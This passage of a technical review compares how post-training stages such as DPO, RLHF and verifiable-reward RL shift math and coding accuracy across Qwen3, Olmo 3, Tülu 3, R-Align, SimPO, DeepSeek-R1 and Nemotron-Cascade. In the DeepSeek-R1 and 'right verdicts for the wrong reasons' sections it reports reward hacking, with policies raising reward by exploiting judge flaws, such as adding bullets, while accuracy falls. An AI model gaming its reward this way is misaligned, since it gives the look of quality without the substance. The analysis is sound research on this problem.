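1. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to write long reasoning.
2. Reasoning RL used GRPO on 3,995 problems with answers that a program could check.
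3. Thinking mode fusion, another round of supervised fine-tuning, added the non-thinking mode.
4. General RL covered more than 20 kinds of task, including instruction following, formatting, tool use and open-ended chat.

In thinking mode, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 83.8% after reasoning RL to 81.9% after fusion, the supervised stage, and 81.4% after general RL. On LiveCodeBench it fell from 68.4% to 67.2% and then 65.7%. Fusion therefore accounts for most of the loss on AIME (1.9 of 2.4 points), while general RL accounts for slightly more than half of the loss on LiveCodeBench (1.5 of 2.7 points).

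The last AIME step is too small to interpret. The Qwen team averaged 64 answers to each of 30 problems. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) provide a rough idea of the noise in *Olmo 3*, a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They ran the same evaluations three times on 14 models. AIME 2024 scores, each averaged over 32 answers per problem, had a typical standard deviation of 0.54 points. With 64 answers, the standard deviation would be about 0.4, and the difference between two such scores would have a standard error of about 0.5. Sampling alone would therefore produce changes of about 0.5 points, but probably not a fall of 1.9. The same check is impossible for LiveCodeBench because the Qwen team does not give the number of answers per problem.

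The team conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks may have weakened the model's specialized ability on hard problems. It accepted the loss to make the model more versatile. Over the same two stages, the thinking-mode score on Arena-Hard, a test of chat quality judged by a model, rose from 86.8 to 93.8. Strict instruction following on IFEval rose from 73.0% to 85.0%.

This conjecture concerns the breadth of the tasks, not the reward model, and the details of the two stages support that distinction. Fusion used no reward during training, yet AIME accuracy still fell, although the team had generated the thinking-mode examples from the model's own output on earlier problems to protect what it had learned. General RL used three types of reward: fixed rules, a language model that compared the answer with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences. Only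 the last resembles a general chat reward model. The report does not specify its share of the training or whether it scored any mathematics.

Two other results are evidence against a general loss of mathematical ability. During general RL, AIME accuracy in non-thinking mode rose from 28.5% to 31.0%, although both modes use the same parameters. The larger Qwen3-235B-A22B also shows no sign of a drop. Its AIME 2024 score reached 85.1% during reasoning RL, and the released model scored 85.7% in thinking mode, though the team may have measured the first score under different settings.

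One possible explanation is that the later stages shortened the model's reasoning. The Qwen team shows that accuracy on math and code rises with the number of thinking tokens the model is allowed to use, and general RL included tasks with length requirements. The stage table doesn't include output lengths, so readers cannot test this explanation.

### Preference pairs in Tülu 3 and Olmo 3

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with mostly verifiable rewards. Their DPO stages show how preference data can affect math and coding accuracy before training on verifiable rewards begins. However, the preference pairs came from very different sources, which matters when interpreting the results.

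For the Tülu 3 models (2024), GPT-4o rated answers from a range of models for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, without tests or answer keys. This is fairly close to a general chat preference signal, although many of the prompts were about math or code. DPO on preference pairs built from these ratings raised MATH accuracy from 31.5% to 42.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 53.7% to 62.3% for the 70-billion-parameter model. HumanEval scores, which the developers report as the chance of at least one correct program in ten attempts, fell from 86.2% to 83.9% for the smaller model and from 92.9% to 92.4% for the larger one. Lambert's summary that the preference stage improved both math and coding therefore fits the math scores better than these code scores.

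Ettinger and colleagues built the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length, without having anyone judge the answers. They took each preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and each rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model's answer is usually better. That assumption is safe for math and code, since the larger model scores 71.0% on AIME 2025 and 89.6% on LiveCodeBench, while the smaller scores 15.2% and 34.4%. These pairs differ in correctness far more often than two fluent chat answers would. About a fifth of the 200,000 prompts were math or coding problems.

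In a side experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers alone, and its accuracy fell from 58.8% to 52.8% on AIME 2025 and from 67.0% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench. DPO on the same answers, paired with the weak model's answers, raised the two scores to 66.3% and 72.6%. The model gained from learning how the strong answers differed from the weak ones.

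For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the researchers added pairs of answers that a GPT model had judged. Their first attempt used a better judge and better answer-writing models than the previous generation of Olmo, but the trained model did worse than it did with the old data. They suspected that all the answers were now so good that the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed. The judged pairs helped only after the researchers added answers from weaker models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. Adding more prompts on a subject did not reliably help either, and extra coding prompts lowered the coding scores.

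The Instruct models made the largest gains. DPO raised the 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 12.7% to 35.2%. Part of that gain may come from longer answers, because a model that used to answer a competition problem in a few lines can improve a good deal by writing out more steps. Ettinger and colleagues found that preference data tends to favor longer answers, that models learn this tendency during DPO, and that MATH and AIME scores rise with response length. They limited the difference in length between the two answers in each pair, but only for the chat and multi-turn data.

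### Drops under mostly verifiable rewards

In Olmo 3's last training stage, programs checked answers to math, coding and instruction-following prompts. A language model graded answers to the remaining fifth, which were general chat prompts, from 0 to 1. If small losses on math were typical of preference rewards, they should be rare in Olmo 3, since programs checked most of the answers in this stage.

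The 7-billion-parameter Think model fell from 74.6% to 71.6% on AIME 2024, a larger drop than Qwen3-32B's over two stages, but rose from 62.7% to 64.6% on AIME 2025. Its accuracy over the 60 problems from both years fell by about half a point, while its accuracy on the full MATH benchmark rose from 92.4% to 95.1%. A 3-point fall on a single year's AIME is therefore poor evidence of damage, regardless of the reward used.

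Longer training at 32 billion parameters raised math accuracy but lowered chat quality, the reverse of Qwen3's pattern. The researchers extended the reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300 and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. AIME 2025 accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.1%, while the score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Coding accuracy on LiveCodeBench barely changed, going from 83.5% to 83.3%.

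### Stage tables from 2026

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the most relevant recent pipeline, in which Amazon trained an open 106-billion-parameter base model in eight stages: SFT, reasoning RL, coding RL, instruction following, three stages of tool use, and then RLHF with a preference reward on open-ended requests. RLHF raised the Arena-Hard score from 83.1 to 89.1 on difficult prompts and from 38.6 to 53.0 on creative writing.

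RLHF's effect on math and code is harder to determine. Chang and colleagues tested each stage mainly on the benchmarks it was meant to improve, so they have no AIME or LiveCodeBench score from just before RLHF. The model scored 88.0% on AIME 2025 after reasoning RL and 88.3% at the end of training, six stages later. Its AIME 2026 score went from 87.4% to 86.7% over the same stages. Its LiveCodeBench score went from 75.9% after coding RL to 76.4% at the end. RLHF could have removed 3 points that the tool-use stages had added, or the reverse, but the finished model lost almost nothing overall. The scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software projects, come a little closer to isolating RLHF's effect. They fell from 67.8% to 65.6% over the last two stages, search training and RLHF.

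In this pipeline, AIME accuracy fell most during reasoning RL, which uses verifiable rewards. It fell from 90.8% to 88.0% on AIME 2025 and from 90.0% to 87.4% on AIME 2026, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 68.2% to 73.5%.

*LUMOS* (2026), an outside evaluation, compares SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, with the checkpoints after reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning consistently improved math performance, but HumanEval pass@1 stayed about the same, and the SFT checkpoints did better on MBPP in most settings.

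Other new tables have the same kinds of measurement problems that make older comparisons hard to interpret. The technical report *Limite 1B* (2026) lists results for the early stages from tests with a limit of 61,440 tokens per answer, and for the last two stages from tests with a limit of 126,976. The gain listed for the first of those two stages therefore includes any benefit from the higher limit. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a matched evaluation in which 40 steps of reinforcement learning raised MATH accuracy from 48.7% to 84.8%. Part of that gain came from the model producing a final answer more often, rather than from better answers.

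### The scores side by side

The table lists the stages for which a developer published both math and coding scores from before and after the stage. The scores are percentages and can be compared within a row but not between models, because test versions and settings differ.

| Model | Stage | Source of the training signal | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | Mode fusion (SFT) | Example answers | AIME 2024: 83.8 → 81.9 | LiveCodeBench: 68.4 → 67.2 |
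| Qwen3-32B, thinking | General RL | Rules, reference answers and a preference reward model | AIME 2024: 81.9 → 81.4 | LiveCodeBench: 67.2 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, non-thinking | General RL | The same | AIME 2024: 28.5 → 31.0 | LiveCodeBench: 31.1 → 31.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO | Pairs rated by GPT-4o | MATH: 31.5 → 42.0 | HumanEval, ten attempts: 86.2 → 83.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO | Pairs rated by GPT-4o | MATH: 53.7 → 62.3 | HumanEval, ten attempts: 92.9 → 92.4 |
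| Olmo 3 Think 7B | DPO | Strong-model against weak-model answers | AIME 2024: 69.6 → 74.6 | LiveCodeBench: 67.8 → 75.1 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | RL | Checkers, plus a judge for chat | AIME 2024: 74.6 → 71.6 | LiveCodeBench: 75.1 → 75.2 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | DPO | Strong-model against weak-model answers | AIME 2024: 73.5 → 76.0 | LiveCodeBench: 75.8 → 81.9 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | RL | Checkers, plus a judge for chat | AIME 2024: 76.0 → 76.8 | LiveCodeBench: 81.9 → 83.5 |
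| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | DPO | Strong-against-weak and GPT-judged pairs | AIME 2024: 6.7 → 23.5 | LiveCodeBench: 20.0 → 18.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | DPO | Strong-against-weak and GPT-judged pairs | AIME 2024: 12.7 → 35.2 | LiveCodeBench: 35.4 → 49.6 |

Math accuracy rose in all six DPO stages on the benchmarks shown. Coding accuracy rose in three and fell in three, by at most 2.3 points. Preference training therefore does not necessarily lower accuracy. But all six stages included math and coding prompts, and the Olmo pairs had a built-in difference in ability that ordinary chat comparisons lack. These results therefore do not show that a reward model trained on everyday conversations would produce the same gains.

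The models with the lowest AIME scores gained the most. The clearest losses from general training were in Qwen3's thinking mode, after a stage devoted only to math and coding. A model that has just had intensive math training probably has more accuracy to lose than one that has had none. However, one report of 2 to 3 point losses is weak evidence for a general rule, and the finished Rufus-Air model kept its scores even though it had also been through reasoning RL.

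Separating the effects of the stages requires branches that start from the same checkpoint. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which studies the values that models express rather than their accuracy, explains that a single sequence cannot separate the effect of one stage from what the model inherited from earlier ones. Its experiments therefore compare five paths, including SFT followed by DPO and then GRPO, and SFT followed by GRPO and then DPO.

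Ettinger and colleagues ran a smaller version of this design on math and code. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, once from the SFT checkpoint and once from the DPO checkpoint. In a single evaluation run after this training, AIME 2025 accuracy was 62.4% without DPO and 64.2% with it, and LiveCodeBench accuracy was 70.7% without DPO and 73.4% with it. The Qwen team has not published the equivalent experiment for Qwen3, which would repeat general RL from the fusion checkpoint with only the preference reward model switched off.

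## Training runs in which accuracy fell

In several controlled training runs, math or coding accuracy fell while chat quality rose. Researchers trained a known model on known prompts against a known reward, and tested it before and after. The effect of a chat reward model is easier to see in such runs than in a finished pipeline, where it is usually one of several training signals.

### Qwen3-8B trained on chat prompts

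*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed example. It used PPO to train Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained as an assistant and solved 67.6% of AIME 2025 problems. The training prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

The reward came from a generative reward model, a language model that reads two answers, writes a comparison and picks the better one. For each training prompt, the researchers used another model, STEP3-VL-10B, to generate a reference answer. The policy received +1 if the reward model chose the policy's answer over the reference, and −1 otherwise. To discourage padding, an answer also received −1 if it was more than 60% longer than a short reference or more than 40% longer than a long one, not counting the policy's reasoning before the answer.

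Lai and colleagues ran this training with six judges and kept all other settings the same. The judges were three versions each of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B: the released model, one trained to pick the answer that the preference label marks as better ("label-trained"), and one trained to pick that answer for the right reason ("reason-trained").

| Judge | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
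|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before RLHF) | 77.6 | 67.6 | 50.8 | 26.5 |
| 8B, as released | 77.7 | 64.8 | 48.8 | 46.6 |
| 8B, label-trained | 73.7 | 58.3 | 47.4 | 53.1 |
| 8B, reason-trained | 75.4 | 64.2 | 51.5 | 59.5 |
| 14B, as released | 76.1 | 64.1 | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| 14B, label-trained | 75.5 | 64.8 | 50.1 | 55.9 |
| 14B, reason-trained | 76.5 | 67.2 | 49.4 | 60.2 |

With the label-trained 8B judge, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on AIME 2025, 3.9 on AIME 2024 and 3.4 on LiveCodeBench, while the chat score on Arena-Hard v2 doubled. The other judges did less damage. Their policies lost between 0.4 and 3.5 points on AIME 2025 and at most 2.0 on LiveCodeBench. Still, 16 of the 18 math and coding scores after training are lower than the starting scores, and the two increases are only 0.1 and 0.7 points. (The paper's discussion gives 75.4 as a LiveCodeBench score for the reason-trained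 8B judge, but that is the AIME 2024 score.)

The four trained judges learned from general preference pairs plus 8,000 pairs about code and 10,000 about math, so they were not pure chat reward models. Accuracy still fell in some runs with these judges, including the run with the largest drop. None of the judges ran the policy's code or checked its answers against a key.

The design isolates the choice of judge, but all six runs used the same prompts and length rule. Either could have caused the part of the decline common to all of them. A run with shuffled rewards would help separate these causes from the judges' preferences, but Lai and colleagues don't report one. They also don't give the strength of any KL penalty.

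### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it prefers the answer that the label marks as better. Lai and colleagues found that this can be a poor guide. They compared Qwen3-14B as released with RRM-32B, a larger model that other researchers had trained specifically as a judge. The two had nearly the same accuracy on three sets of preference pairs:

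| Test set | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B spurious correctness | RRM-32B spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Each judge then supervised the training of a Qwen3-8B policy under the same setup. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score over chat, science, math, coding and instruction-following benchmarks kept improving only with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. The paper gives only the average for RRM-32B, so it is unclear how much of the collapse was in math or code.

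To explain the difference, the researchers read the judges' written comparisons. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One answer consoles the user and offers advice in a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practice more. The judge correctly prefers the first, but its stated reason is that bullets are easier to scan. A policy trained against a judge like this can raise its reward by adding bullets without improving the content.

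Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and define it as the share of a judge's correct verdicts that come with the wrong reasons. They measure it in three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro writes a reference explanation of why the preferred answer is better. For HelpSteer3 it works from human reviewers' comments, and for the other two sets from the label alone.
2. Gemini 3 Pro picks out the decisive factors in that explanation, such as a factual error.
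3. It checks whether the judge's comparison names those factors. A judge that complains about tone when the real problem is a calculation error fails the check.

The fidelity score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right:

$$F = A\,(1 - S)$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $S$ is spurious correctness. On HelpSteer3 this gives 0.741 × 0.600, or 44.5%, for Qwen3-14B and 0.747 × 0.410, or 30.6%, for RRM-32B.

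Across the judges tested, a judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.37 with the policy's average score after training, while its fidelity score had a correlation of 0.95. These figures appear to rest on seven runs, the six in the first table and the one with RRM-32B. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the lower correlation is about −0.5 to 0.9. Recalculating from the published scores without the RRM-32B run gives 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so the gap between the two correlations depends almost entirely on that run.

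The average also includes large gains on chat benchmarks. If it covers only the two AIME exams and LiveCodeBench, fidelity and ordinary accuracy both have a correlation of about 0.5 with it across the six runs with published scores. The data therefore don't show that fidelity predicts math and coding accuracy better than ordinary accuracy does. Spurious correctness also doesn't explain the largest drop. On HelpSteer3, it was 44.6% for the label-trained 8B judge and 45.8% for the same model as released, but the policies trained with them lost 9.3 and 2.8 points on AIME 2025, respectively.

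A more direct test is to change how the judges are trained. A reason-trained judge was rewarded only if its verdict was correct and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated its reasons as matching the reference explanation. Compared with label training, this lowered spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 from 44.6% to 34.6% for the 8B judge and from 46.9% to 29.2% for the 14B judge. The policy's loss on AIME 2025 shrank from 9.3 points to 3.4 with the 8B judge and from 2.8 to 0.4 with the 14B judge. On LiveCodeBench, the policy did better with the reason-trained 8B judge than with the label-trained one, but slightly worse with the reason-trained 14B judge.

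The measure has limits. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also graded the judges against them, so a high fidelity score may partly reflect similarity to Gemini. Its grading agreed well with human judgments on 53 cases, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90. A judge's written reasons may also differ from what determined its verdict.

### PPO with 17 reward models

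A larger set of runs shows that a poor reward model does not always lower a policy's overall scores. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with PPO against 17 reward models, using the prompts from Tülu 3's preference data and a KL coefficient of 0.05. Before PPO, the checkpoint averaged 54.1 over nine benchmarks.

| Reward models | Number | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Policy's average after PPO |
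|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tülu models, trained on preference data that included Tülu's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Built from Tülu models, trained only on other preference data | 2 | 65.6 and 66.7 | 57.0 and 58.5 |

Only one policy finished below its starting average. Its reward model chose the best of four answers 6.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Training with another poor reward model, which had an accuracy of 21.9%, left the policy's average almost unchanged at 54.2. Some of the poor reward models were trained on preference labels that the researchers had deliberately reversed.

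The most accurate reward models produced some of the smallest gains. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the policy and the model from which the reward model was built. The effect persisted when they repeated those runs with a weaker KL penalty. Scores on an older benchmark, the first RewardBench, also predicted policies' results poorly. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.21 (p = 0.51) between those scores and results on math, code and safety tasks, compared with 0.55 (p = 0.07) for its own scores.

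The apparent conflict between these runs and the declines in *R-Align* may come from differences in reporting and in the starting models. Malik and colleagues don't publish separate math and coding scores for the runs, so gains on some benchmarks could hide a loss on another. They also report the best checkpoint from each training configuration, which hides any decline later in training. Their policy began as an SFT checkpoint with much room to improve, whereas Qwen3-8B had already been through extensive reasoning training.

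### DeepSeek-R1's reward curve

Scores taken during training can show whether accuracy falls as the reward rises. The report on the reasoning model *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an example in its supplement. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness closely resembles a general chat reward model. DeepSeek trained it on 66,000 preference pairs, none of which had a reasoning question as the prompt.

DeepSeek had taken precautions against known biases. It used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order. It kept only pairs whose average scores clearly differed, and kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset. For helpfulness, the reward model scored only the final summary shown to the user, not the reasoning before it.

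Performance on Codeforces problems fell during training while the reward rose. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking, meaning that the policy exploits flaws in the reward model. This is the same pattern as over-optimization, with coding performance declining. For the released model, DeepSeek used the preference reward only near the end of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer use could lead to such hacking.

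The supplement leaves out most of the details needed to identify the cause. It omits the model's name, the prompts used in the run, and whether the policy was also rewarded for correct code. It also includes no matching run without the helpfulness reward. The figure shows only Codeforces results, so it is not evidence about math. The reward model may have favored worse programs if it was scoring code, or the coding loss may have been a side effect if it was scoring only chat answers.

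### GSM8K after DPO and its variants

The largest published drops in accuracy come from older experiments with DPO. *SimPO* (Meng et al., 2024) compared nine ways of training on preference pairs, each applied to four starting models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of these, Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base, were base models that the researchers had first fine-tuned on chat data, and the other two were released assistants. The preference data focused on helpfulness.

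The table gives GSM8K accuracy for four of the methods. SimPO is similar to DPO but uses no reference model and averages the log-probability over the tokens of an answer. KTO treats answers as individually good or bad, and ORPO adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | SimPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 38.5 | 42.2 |
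| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 57.0 | 64.6 |

Accuracy fell in 29 of the 36 combinations of method and starting model. DPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's accuracy by 18.9 points, so that it solved 249 fewer problems, while its Arena-Hard score rose from 22.3 to 32.6. All seven gains were in the two models that had started as base models.

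Meng and colleagues made the preference pairs for Llama-3-Instruct by using a reward model, PairRM, to rank the policy's own sampled answers. They later repeated the experiment with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. Chat scores improved, and GSM8K accuracy after DPO was 54.5%, compared with 49.8% with PairRM. Better preference labels therefore recovered about a quarter of the accuracy lost in the first experiment.

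Meng and colleagues suggest several explanations for the losses, including the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In a later test with Llama-3-Instruct, a higher rate improved chat scores but caused severe forgetting on GSM8K, while a lower rate preserved more accuracy with slightly lower chat quality.

Another possible cause is the DPO loss, which depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Training can widen that gap while making both answers less probable. In math, a correct solution may differ from a wrong one by a single token, as with "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". If training lowers the probability of the tokens they share, it also makes the correct solution less likely.

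Adding a supervised loss on preferred answers can counteract the fall in accuracy. In the ArmoRM experiment, it raised SimPO's GSM8K accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%. RRHF also includes a supervised loss, but it reduced Mistral-Base's accuracy from 28.1% to 4.8%.

Some of the measured decline may come from the evaluation. Meng and colleagues mention that the chat templates used in training and testing may have differed. *LSC-DPO* (2026) retested the released SimPO checkpoints and got very similar scores, which makes a simple error unlikely. But both evaluations followed the same protocol, so any template mismatch could have affected both. *LSC-DPO*'s new method did not lower GSM8K accuracy on either Llama3-8B or Qwen3-8B, so such losses are avoidable in at least some settings.

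### Which drops exceed the noise

The GSM8K losses have the strongest statistical support. The benchmark has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is at most about 1.9 points, even if the scores are treated as independent. DPO's losses of 6.4, 7.7 and 18.9 points are therefore well outside the noise, though its loss of 0.2 points on Mistral-Instruct is within it. SimPO's four losses, which range from 5.2 to 18.0 points, also exceed the noise.

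*R-Align* reports no error bars for its AIME results, but it must have used at least seven answers per problem, because an average of 67.6% on 30 problems is impossible with fewer. Scaling the run-to-run variation measured for Olmo 3 to seven answers gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference between two scores, and more answers would make it smaller. By this rough estimate, the 9.3-point drop on AIME 2025 is far too large to be sampling noise, and the 3.9-point drop on AIME 2024 is probably too large as well. The declines of around 3 points with other judges are borderline individually. Their common direction is weaker evidence than independent comparisons would give, because all six runs share one "before" score and would all look worse if it were unusually high.

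Whether the largest drop would carry over to new problems depends on how it was spread across the problems tested. Averaged over both AIME exams, the policy lost 6.6 points, or about four of the 60 problems. If it went from always solving four problems to never solving them, and the rest stayed the same, the paired standard error would be 3.2 points, about half the drop. If its success rate instead fell by 20 points on each of 20 problems, the standard error would be only 1.2 points. Lai and colleagues don't publish per-problem results. They also report only one run per judge, so part of the gap between the 9.3-point drop and the 2.8-point drop with the untrained 8B judge could come from chance in training.

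The paper doesn't give the number of LiveCodeBench problems or the number of answers to each, so the significance of the 3.4-point loss is unclear. The Codeforces decline in *DeepSeek-R1* also has no error estimate.

### What the losing runs have in common

The policies in *R-Align* and *SimPO* could solve a fair share of the test problems before training. The training prompts came from general chat data, and no part of the reward checked whether a solution was correct. In both papers, chat scores rose as accuracy fell, so a developer who looked only at chat benchmarks would have considered most of these runs successful.

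The change in accuracy seems to depend a good deal on the starting model. Meng and colleagues tested nine methods on four models. All nine lowered the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3-Instruct, the strongest of the four on that benchmark, but four of them raised the accuracy of Mistral-Base, the weakest. Results can also be very different when reinforcement learning starts from a base model. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that a model trained this way against a chat reward model reached 79.2% on MATH-500, almost the same as the 79.8% reached with verifiable math rewards.

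However, accuracy does not always fall when RLHF starts from a capable model and uses only chat prompts. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that RLHF from an SFT checkpoint, with no math or coding prompts and no KL penalty, improved scores on both math and coding benchmarks.

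## Training runs in which accuracy held or rose

Math and coding accuracy held or rose in several other runs that trained against a learned reward model on mostly chat prompts. The largest coding gains are in *Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's report on reasoning models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. NVIDIA ran RLHF directly after supervised fine-tuning and before any training on verifiable rewards, and tested the models before and after it, so the comparison isolates the effect of RLHF better than most published results do.

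### NVIDIA's setup

NVIDIA fine-tuned two Qwen3 base models on example answers of up to 32,000 tokens. This produced 8B and 14B "thinking" models, which always reason at length before answering, and an 8B "unified" model, which can also answer directly.

NVIDIA trained the reward model from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 82,000 preference pairs, using the Bradley-Terry loss. More than half of the pairs came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. HelpSteer3 covers science, mathematics and code as well as general requests, so the training data included preferences about technical answers. NVIDIA also generated pairs to train the reward model to prefer a weaker model's answer to the right question over a stronger model's answer to a slightly different one.

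RLHF used GRPO for about 800 steps, with eight answers per prompt and no KL penalty. The prompts came from the reward model's training data, excluding those about math and competitive programming. Another passage describes the remaining prompts as free of all code, so it is unclear whether everyday coding requests stayed in. NVIDIA removed the math prompts because including them had lowered AIME 2025 accuracy by 2% in an early experiment.

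The reward model normally scored only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. During training, the reasoning and answer together were limited to 12,000 tokens. If the policy was still reasoning when it reached the limit, the reward model scored the whole unfinished text, usually low, because its training data contained no such text. If an answer to an English prompt slipped into another language, it got the lowest reward in the batch.

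| Benchmark | 8B thinking | 8B unified | 14B thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 → 86.4 | 83.6 → 86.1 | 86.9 → 88.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 → 75.1 | 72.8 → 75.0 | 81.1 → 81.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 → 67.3 | 56.7 → 67.2 | 63.1 → 72.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 30.2 → 33.3 | 26.1 → 28.2 | 34.5 → 38.8 |
| Arena-Hard | 71.7 → 89.9 | 70.0 → 90.1 | 76.9 → 93.1 |
| IFEval | 66.3 → 45.5 | 70.8 → 50.1 | 69.8 → 56.2 |

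All 12 math and coding scores rose. The LiveCodeBench gains are much larger than sampling noise would explain. That test has 454 problems, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 3.3 points, even if the two scores are treated as independent and based on one answer per problem. Each SWE-bench gain is about one standard error under the same assumptions, so these gains are convincing mainly because all three models improved. The 14B model's 0.7-point gain on AIME 2025 could easily be sampling noise.

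RLHF against this reward model did not damage math or coding, but it lowered scores on one benchmark, IFEval, by 14 to 21 points. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers obey instructions such as "do not use commas". NVIDIA attributes the drop to an overlap between the RLHF prompts and the test prompts, and to a reward model whose preferences can conflict with strict constraints. The next stage, which rewarded obeying such constraints, raised the 8B thinking model's score from 45.5% to 83.3%.

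### Finishing more answers or solving more problems

NVIDIA's explanation for the gains is that RLHF made the models less repetitive and verbose, which improves reasoning when the length of an answer is limited. The limit in testing was 64,000 tokens. To see what this explanation requires, write accuracy as

$$A = f\,q$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that finish within the limit and $q$ is the accuracy of those that finish. A model that finishes 84% of its answers and gets 67% of those right scores 56%. If RLHF makes it finish every answer and $q$ stays the same, it scores 67% without having become any better at solving problems.

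These are roughly the 8B thinking model's scores on LiveCodeBench. If its gain came only from finishing more answers, at least 16% of the SFT checkpoint's answers must have hit the limit. The same calculation gives at least 13% for the 14B model on LiveCodeBench and 5% for the 8B thinking model on AIME 2025. The true shares would have to be higher if most of the unfinished answers were to hard problems, because the model would often get those wrong even if it finished.

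For comparison, NVIDIA found that small and medium SFT checkpoints left 15% to 20% of AIME answers unfinished with a limit of 32,000 tokens. With twice that limit, it is plausible that 5% were unfinished, so finishing more answers could account for the whole AIME gain. The LiveCodeBench gain is harder to explain this way, because the models would have to run out of tokens on coding problems about as often as the SFT checkpoints did on AIME with half the limit. That could happen if many answers got stuck repeating themselves, since a repeating answer would reach any limit.

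The token counts support part of the explanation. On LiveCodeBench, the unified model used far fewer reasoning tokens after RLHF, and its accuracy rose on easy, medium and hard problems. Easy problems don't need 64,000 tokens, so the gain on them suggests either that the SFT checkpoint was getting stuck or that RLHF also improved answers it was already completing.

Shortening the reasoning did not by itself improve accuracy. The next stage cut token use by another 20%, and accuracy fell by 0.5%. Training on verifiable math rewards then lengthened the reasoning again and raised accuracy on medium problems. These results fit the idea that RLHF had removed unnecessary text and left little of it to cut.

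Two further tests would help show whether accuracy rose because RLHF helped the model finish its answers. The first would rerun the SFT checkpoint with a much higher output limit and check for loops. The second would compare the SFT and RLHF checkpoints only on problems that both always finish. If the gain disappears in the second test, it came from finishing more answers. This matters to other developers because a model that already finishes its answers can't gain in this way.

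Even if the whole accuracy gain came from more responses finishing, the reward model's preferences may have contributed little. Low scores for unfinished text, combined with the 12,000-token limit, already reward concise reasoning. Repeating the run with a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 for not finishing would be a useful control. A run with shuffled scores would also help, since some Qwen models have improved even with random rewards.

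One of NVIDIA's side experiments suggests that the choice of reward model matters for math. The researchers trained another 7B reasoning model with reward models of several sizes. AIME 2025 accuracy was about 3% higher with the 72B reward model than with the 7B one, while coding scores differed by less than 1%. The policy raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the 7B reward model, but answer lengths were much more stable with the 72B one.

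### Reward-model size and prompts under PPO

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied the reward model's size and the prompts. Their policy was the SFT version of Tülu 2 13B, built on Llama 2. They trained 13B and 70B reward models on UltraFeedback, which contains general prompts with answers that a language model rated on several qualities. They also trained both sizes on a larger mixture that added several other preference sets, including one about mathematics.

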